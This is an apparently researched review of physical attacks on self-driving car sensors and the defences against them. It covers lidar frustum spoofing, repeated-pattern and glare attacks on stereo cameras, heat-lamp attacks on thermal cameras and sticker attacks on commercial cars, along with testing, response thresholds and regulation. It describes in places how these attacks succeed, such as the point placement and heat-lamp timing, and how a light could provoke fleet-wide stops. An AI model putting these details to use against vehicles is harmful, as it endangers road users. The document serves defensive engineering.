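Petit and colleagues suggested varying the time between lidar pulses unpredictably, skipping some pulses, or adding a lidar with a different wavelength. The first two resemble random capture timing in a camera. An echo that arrives after a skipped pulse cannot come from the lidar's own light. These countermeasures were untested, and Petit and colleagues note that varying the interval is difficult for a rotating lidar, which needs the exact angle of every pulse.

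Comparing lidar with a camera is a stronger defence against crude attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated false lidar points without trying to match them to anything the camera could see. This attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four algorithms they tested that combined both sensors. The exception was EPNET, where nearly 40% of detections were false even without an attack.

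They then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight to it. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the car in the image appeared to match the false points. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in the image covers. In one example, a car 25 m away produced 238 real lidar points. Twenty false points centred about 7 m behind it were enough to make the algorithm report the car there instead.

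The car's apparent size gives only a weak warning. A 1.5 m high car at 25 m looks about as tall in the image as a 1.9 m high van at 32 m, so the software could mistake the car for a more distant van.

All eight algorithms the team examined were vulnerable, including those that used both sensors. In a test of seven of them, the attack could create a false object near almost every real car 15 to 40 m away. A car counted as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of points worked. An attacker on the road would not know the best combination in advance, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The team simulated most of the attacks on recorded driving data. Its physical test showed that an attacker could place and move false points behind a real car, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving.

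A check can also reject real objects. One defence, CARLO, rejects an object if too many lidar points seem to pass through it. Hallyburton and colleagues found that an attacker could place false points behind a real car to make CARLO reject it. At 50 m, the attack worked more than 40% of the time for some settings.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a newer attack that creates false obstacles without a laser, by using mirrors to redirect a lidar's own pulses. The paper also explains that rejecting every lidar detection the camera cannot confirm could be dangerous, because in poor light the camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects clearly.

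The same study proposes checking the obstacle's position with a thermal camera, which showed no separate heat source where the mirror created a false object. This check works better for confirming a pedestrian than for ruling out an obstacle, because a fallen box that has cooled to the road's temperature could also be hard to see in a thermal image.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras could expose a frustum attack because they measure distance without lidar. Butcher (2022) reported in *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* that Spencer Hallyburton called them a more reliable consistency check. But Hallyburton said that no software had been sufficiently validated to determine whether stereo and lidar data agreed, or what to do if they did not. Full protection would also require several stereo pairs around the car.

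A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length in pixels × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity

If two cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 4,000 pixels, an object 20 m away has a disparity of 60 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 10 cm on the object repeat every 20 pixels in the image. The software can then match a stripe in one image with a neighbouring stripe in the other, which changes the disparity to 80 or 40 pixels and the calculated distance to 15 m or 30 m.

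The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness in which researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and says that ordinary fences can cause similar errors.

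The university's announcement of September 2026 does not give success rates. It says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but size and design clearly matter. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect. The system measured 7.1 m for a patch 7 m away, and the researchers had to add more structure to the pattern to mislead it. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also describes patches built from repeated blocks, tested with a ground vehicle approaching from 10 m to 2 m.

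An attacker can mislead stereo cameras in other ways. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack in which two light sources create glare in both cameras. The software matches the glare from one source in the left image with the glare from the other in the right image, so it calculates a false distance. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, designed a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes its measured depth blend into that of the background.

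In each case, comparing the two cameras fails because both record the misleading pattern or light. Lidar could still measure the correct distance to a car with a checkerboard projected on it, because the projection does not change the car's shape. The Florida team instead changed the stereo software. It added a step to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches, and it modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested both changes in simulation and with a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no figures for how well they worked.

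### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit as heat, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 µm. The near-infrared lamps that mislead ordinary cameras emit light at about 1 µm or less, outside this range. A thermal camera could therefore still detect a pedestrian whom such a lamp had hidden from an ordinary camera. To mislead both cameras, the attacker would also need a suitable heat source.

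Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that a cheap heat lamp can mislead a thermal camera. They studied three cameras used in autonomous systems and found three weaknesses.

The first comes from adjusting contrast. The camera has to compress thousands of raw values into 256 levels of brightness. As a simplified example, if a scene ranges from 10 to 40 °C and the camera spreads these temperatures evenly across the levels, a person at 33 °C differs from a 20 °C background by about 110 levels. If an exhaust pipe at 200 °C enters the scene, the difference shrinks to about 17 levels. Real cameras use more complex methods to preserve contrast, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that these can behave similarly when temperatures in the scene vary widely.

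When a car drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian beside a heat lamp, all three object detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one of the cameras. With the least affected camera, the detectors missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78% of images.

The second weakness comes from calibration, which typically repeats every two to five minutes. If a camera faces a heat source while it recalibrates, it can wrongly correct the pixels that received the heat. The source's shape then stays in later images, even after the car has driven away. In road tests, the detectors reported a false obstacle at rates of at least 91.8% with one camera, 83.6% with another and 55.1% with the third. Heat can also reflect inside the lens and create a ghost image, though this required a lamp within about 2 m of the camera.

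Combining thermal and visible images did not solve the problem. The contrast weakness lowered average precision, a measure of detection quality, by up to 50% for the thermal detectors and by 45% for models that combined both types of image. The ordinary camera did not record the heat, but the combined models still relied on the damaged thermal image. A system that compared separate results from the two cameras might have detected the disagreement, though the team did not test one.

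The team's defences correct the image before detection. Ignoring the sharp peak of very hot pixels reduced the loss of precision from 50% to 4%. Another defence pauses calibration for pixels that have been warming continuously for too long, and a third suppresses ghost images. In tests, these two removed the false obstacles. The experiments used small lamps at close range, and the team did not report testing attacks redesigned to get round these defences.

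*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, distinguishes attacks that change a person's apparent heat pattern from other thermal attacks. In one earlier study, a $5 board of small bulbs reduced average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. Correcting the camera's contrast or calibration might not help against this kind of attack, because the camera records a real pattern of heat.

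### What sensors deployed vehicles carry

The two best-known driverless programmes in the United States have taken opposite approaches. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system, announced in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and bases its driving software on cameras.

Some companies have also added thermal cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues list Zoox, Nuro, Waymo's trucking programme and the bus developer Adastec, citing company documents and announcements from 2020 to 2025. These companies' current vehicles may carry different equipment.

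Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when they disagree. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar and radar. Waymo uses all three and argues that each type of sensor can compensate for the others' weaknesses, for example in darkness or bad weather.

The attack studies support part of each argument. CARLO's mistakes show that a poorly designed check can discard the detection of a real car, and each added sensor gives an attacker something else to manipulate. But removing lidar eliminates the disagreement between sensors without correcting the camera's error. In Hallyburton and colleagues' tests, disagreement with the camera stopped most of the crude lidar attacks. A camera-only car hit by a blinding attack has no comparable independent measurement of whether the road ahead is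 clear.

The choice between these designs matters less when an attacker changes a traffic light or the number on a sign. Both kinds of car then depend on another camera, with different timing, optics or filtering, that can see the same object. For permanent signs, they also depend on an up-to-date map.

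## Testing the defences and deciding how the vehicle responds

Researchers have tested most of these defences with one camera and against one attack, assuming the attacker didn't know about the defence. Before relying on a defence, a carmaker needs to find out whether it still works when the attacker adapts to it, and whether the errors it prevents would have changed how the car drives. The carmaker also has to decide what the car does when a defence raises an alarm, because an attacker can exploit that response.

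### A test procedure

1. State what the attacker knows and controls. For a stripe attack, this covers the camera's frame rate and exposure, the start of each frame, the recognition model, the defence itself and the places where a lamp could stand.
2. Measure performance without an attack, with the defence on and off. Include low sun, rain, darkness and flickering LED signals, since these are likely to cause false alarms.
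3. Repeat the published attack with the defence off. If the attack fails on the unprotected camera, the test cannot show that the defence works.
4. Switch the defence on and let an adaptive attacker redesign the attack around it.
5. Vary distance, speed, ambient light and exposure, separately and together.
6. Test the whole vehicle, first in simulation and then on a closed track.

Step 3 needs control trials with the same lamp, like the steady and randomly flashing light that Domeke and colleagues used.

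*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) illustrates the need for step 4. Scratches on a camera lens produced streaks that distorted the software's distance estimates. Adversarial training stopped working once the researchers redesigned the attack for the retrained model. Removing lens flare in software reduced the error but risked deleting real parts of the scene. A second camera did not help. When one lens of a stereo pair was scratched, the system reported that a surface 21 m away was about 2 m away.

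Step 5 matters because an attack's strength can vary with the setting. In Guo and colleagues' road test, when the sign first came into the camera's view, the classifier misread it in 77.6% of frames and assigned it the attacker's chosen class in 46.7%. Within 25 m, these figures rose above 97% and 80% respectively. Speeds of 10, 20 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference, though the team expected delays in its equipment to matter at much higher speeds. Brighter surroundings weakened the attack. A defence tested only on distant signs in strong sunlight could therefore look better than it is.

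The tests should record every output, not just the one under attack. Kühr and colleagues placed a stop sign 10 m from a camera and aimed the laser of an ordinary rangefinder at the lens from just below the sign. The detector missed the sign in a normal image but found it in an HDR image, with a confidence score of 0.99. In both images it also mistook a building for a train, which it had not done without the laser. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate for HDR.

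The number of repetitions limits what a carmaker can conclude. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. About 300 independent runs without a successful attack would lower that limit to 1%.

Simulation makes so many passes affordable. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of attacks and defences, put the cost of a real test vehicle at about $250,000. The researchers built a test platform mainly around simulation after finding that simulated results for representative attacks correlated closely with physical ones. For light attacks, the simulator also has to reproduce the camera's row timing, saturation and automatic exposure, and track tests can check whether it does.

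### Wrong frames, lasting errors and wrong decisions

The share of misread frames shows how an attack affects the recogniser. The attack's success over consecutive frames shows whether the error lasts long enough to affect the result despite voting across frames or object tracking. Whether the car then makes a wrong driving decision, such as failing to brake, also depends on its speed, its other sensors and what else is on the road.

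These measures can differ widely. The 2022 review cites an estimate that an attack on camera-based object detection could succeed in up to 98% of cases without affecting object tracking. But Köhler and colleagues' driving simulation showed that fewer errors do not guarantee safer driving.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and traced how an error would have to pass through each part of the driving software to cause harm. A false object close to the car can trigger braking directly. One farther away can also trigger braking if the tracker follows it for several frames and the software predicts that it will enter the car's path. A test should therefore log the output of each stage so engineers can see where an error stopped or grew.

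### What happened on cars already on sale

The best evidence on how differently attacks perform in the laboratory and on commercial cars comes from sticker attacks rather than light-based ones. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They put patterned stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to keep the cars from detecting them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool publicly available recognition models.

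Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and model, 28 failed in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred the same attacks to other models. The two successful combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three attempts, so a low average can conceal a serious weakness in one product.

One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each parked car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. By comparison, ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than 3 seconds.

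Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has m separate opportunities to read and memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability f at each:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = f^m

chance of creating a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five opportunities and f = 50%, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign but a 97% chance of making the car store a false one. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to reassess three hiding attacks whose designers had full access to the recognition model. The attacks succeeded in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames on average, but their calculated success rate against a car with memory was only 5.2% to 45.1%.

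These formulas treat the opportunities as independent. A lamp that lights the sign throughout the approach could cause the same error every time, and memory would then help less than calculated. Wang and colleagues also drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars about six times as long to read each sign as they would have at 30 mph. The attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

The study did not cover attacks that make a car read one sign as another, as GhostStripe does. The effect of these attacks depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to succeed at long range, where GhostStripe was weakest. If a later reading replaces the first, the attacker can wait until the car is close. A carmaker should test both cases and treat a change from "stop" to "priority road" as a conflict, not an update.

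Memory also changes what a defence has to achieve. Restoring the correct reading for about a second may be enough to counter an attack that hides a sign, but a defence against a false sign has to work for the whole approach. Wang and colleagues point out this difference but leave tests of defences to future work.

### The shortage of work on sensor defences

Kühr and colleagues found in 2024 that only four of the 42 security papers they reviewed dealt purely with defences. One concerned image processing, three concerned the recognition software, and none concerned the sensor. They also found no attack or defence that accounted for the colour filters over the pixels, even though carmakers often use different filters from those in ordinary cameras.

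The finding no longer holds for every kind of attack. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) presents a way to detect electromagnetic interference with a sensor's readout, and describes existing systems as lacking effective defences. The gap appears to remain for light attacks. The infrared-filter test and the check that rejects inconsistent exposures both appeared in 2026 papers that were mainly about attacks.

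Defences for lidar are further ahead than those for cameras. Zhang and colleagues report that newer lidar models randomise their pulse timing and give pulses recognisable patterns, although stronger attacks can still overcome these defences. The hardware defences they describe also cover radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but not cameras.

### What to do when the car suspects an attack

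Ignoring the camera is the least disruptive response if the car can discard only the affected reading. It could disregard a speed-limit sign that appears striped in the image, keep the previous limit and still use the camera for lane markings. But it cannot simply ignore a traffic light, and a camera-only car that loses most of its image has little other information to steer by.

Slowing down gives the car more time to collect evidence. If it brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it needs about 31 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 m from 30 km/h. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the camera could see the whole sign from 32 m, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would have almost no time to wait for a clearer reading. If the alarm is false, slowing gently also does less harm than an emergency stop.

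Handing control to the driver takes too long to solve the immediate problem, so the car needs a safe response of its own in the meantime. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, generally gives an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 50 km/h the car travels 139 m in that time, so it would pass the sign long before the handover had to be complete. In a car with ordinary driver assistance, the driver is already responsible, and a warning that sign recognition is unavailable may be enough.

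Stopping is appropriate when the car can no longer confirm that the road ahead is clear. Before stopping, it should leave the traffic lane if its remaining sensors show a safe way to do so. A sudden stop in the lane risks a collision from behind, and a stop at a junction or level crossing could be worse than driving slowly out of the attacker's light.

### How an attacker could provoke a stop

An attacker who only wants to stop the car can use any light that reliably triggers the detector. This takes less skill than projecting a precise pattern of stripes and requires no copy of the recognition model. A car that stopped whenever its camera reported poor visibility could have the same weakness as the home security camera that Domeke and colleagues tested.

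An attacker may not need to deceive a sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which ordinary objects placed at selected points made the planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. The problem is larger for robotaxis, because one lamp at a busy junction could stop every passing car in the fleet.

The car should therefore respond more strongly only when the evidence is stronger. An alarm from a single sign could make it slow down and discard the reading. Stopping would require stronger evidence, such as a blinded camera and no lidar confirmation that the road is clear. If lidar shows a clear road, the car could continue slowly until it is out of the light. A fleet operator could also compare alarms by location and route other cars away from a suspicious junction. These measures are untested, and an attacker could trigger false alarms to close a route.

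The alarm threshold determines how many needless responses the carmaker accepts in order to catch more attacks. For Guo and colleagues' alarm for changing sign readings, the more sensitive setting caught an extra 43% of all targeted attacks but gave false alarms in about 5.1% more cases. Assume that these rates apply once per sign and that one sign in 100,000 is under attack. The sensitive setting is then worthwhile when:

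0.00001 × 0.43 × (harm of a missed attack) > 0.99999 × 0.051 × (harm of a needless response)

For the sensitive threshold to be worthwhile, a missed attack would have to be about 12,000 times as harmful as a needless response. That might be true if the response is to discard a doubtful reading or ease off the accelerator, but it is unlikely for an emergency stop in traffic. A carmaker could use the sensitive threshold for the mild responses, and require a stricter one and evidence from a second source before the vehicle stops.

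### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections, and monitor and respond to attacks on vehicles in use. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

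The regulation's list of example threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the list does not mention light aimed at a camera. The list is not exhaustive, so a manufacturer still has to consider such an attack if it poses a relevant risk.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to carry out this work during a vehicle's design, production and use. It requires manufacturers to analyse threats and risks, but it does not prescribe any particular camera defence or mention light attacks. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the 2021 edition was due for review in 2026.

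Kühr and colleagues applied the standard's method by scoring impact and feasibility from 1 to 4, multiplying the two scores and scaling the result to a maximum of 5. An attack with major impact (3) and high feasibility (4) gets a risk score of 4. A defence that reduces feasibility to low (2) lowers the risk score to 2. The lower score is justified only if the attack remains difficult after an adaptive attacker has tried to get round the defence.

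ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not require tests with a deliberate attacker. Testers can still use glare recordings made for this standard to measure how often an attack detector mistakes ordinary glare for an attack.

None of these three documents sets a maximum success rate for light attacks or specifies a test lamp, distance or exposure. A carmaker could comply with all three using a camera that nobody has tested against a stripe attack.

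### A worked selection for two vehicles

The table shows a reasonable selection of defences for two vehicles, given the current evidence. The first is a car already on the road, with one forward-facing rolling-shutter camera, a radar, a basic speed-limit map and a driver. It can be changed only through software updates. The second is a new robotaxi whose designers can still choose the sensors.

| Defence | Car already sold | New robotaxi |
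|---|---|---|
| Global shutter | Not possible | Consider for an additional sign-reading camera, not the main one |
| Random scan order | Not possible | Ask suppliers, but do not depend on it |
| Random frame timing | Use if the camera's firmware allows it | Use, with accurate time stamps for every sensor |
| Infrared filter | Not possible | Fit to at least one camera that reads signs and signals |
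| HDR protection | Reject inconsistent exposures if the software can access them | Choose a sensor that captures the brightness range at once |
| Attack detection | Row-by-row stripe check and an alarm for changing readings | The same, on every camera that reads signs |
| Image repair | Leave out at first | Leave out at first |
| Training on attacked images | Include in the next model update | Include from the start |
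| Other sensors and maps | Compare speed limits with the map and obstacles with radar | Compare separate results from cameras, lidar, radar and a reviewed map |

In a car already sold, the stripe check should come first, because it has worked on real stripes. The carmaker would have to repeat the test on its own camera. When the check finds stripes, the car should discard the reading and refuse any increase in the speed limit that depends on it. To limit false warnings, it should alert the driver only if the problem persists.

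Random frame timing might help the alarm that detects changing readings, but the combination is untested, so the carmaker should try it on a few test cars before a general release. Image repair can wait because it could produce signs that look clean but are wrong.

If the camera has no infrared filter, the manufacturer should measure how far infrared light alters its readings and restrict functions that act on a sign without confirmation. For instance, the car could display a new speed limit but accelerate only after the driver accepts it.

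For the robotaxi, the main decision is to use two cameras with different weaknesses. They should have different focal lengths and frame timing, and at least one should have an infrared filter. The main camera keeps a rolling shutter for its dynamic range and low-light performance. A separate global-shutter camera for signs is worth its cost only if tests show that it corrects the main camera's errors.

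The software should produce separate object lists from the cameras and lidar before combining them, so that the car can still brake for a pedestrian that the lidar detects but the cameras miss. The map also needs some independence from the cameras. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single roadside flashlight corrupted a map that a vehicle was building as it drove. A robotaxi should therefore not use a new map entry from an attacked camera to confirm that camera's reading.

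Traffic lights are the hardest case. If the two cameras disagree about a signal, the car should treat it as red and wait at the line, provided it can stop there safely. An attacker could use this rule to delay the car, but waiting at a junction is less dangerous than entering it on a false green. After a set time, the car could ask a remote operator to examine both cameras' images. The connection to the operator would need its own protection, because someone who took control of it could send the car through a red light without attacking the cameras.
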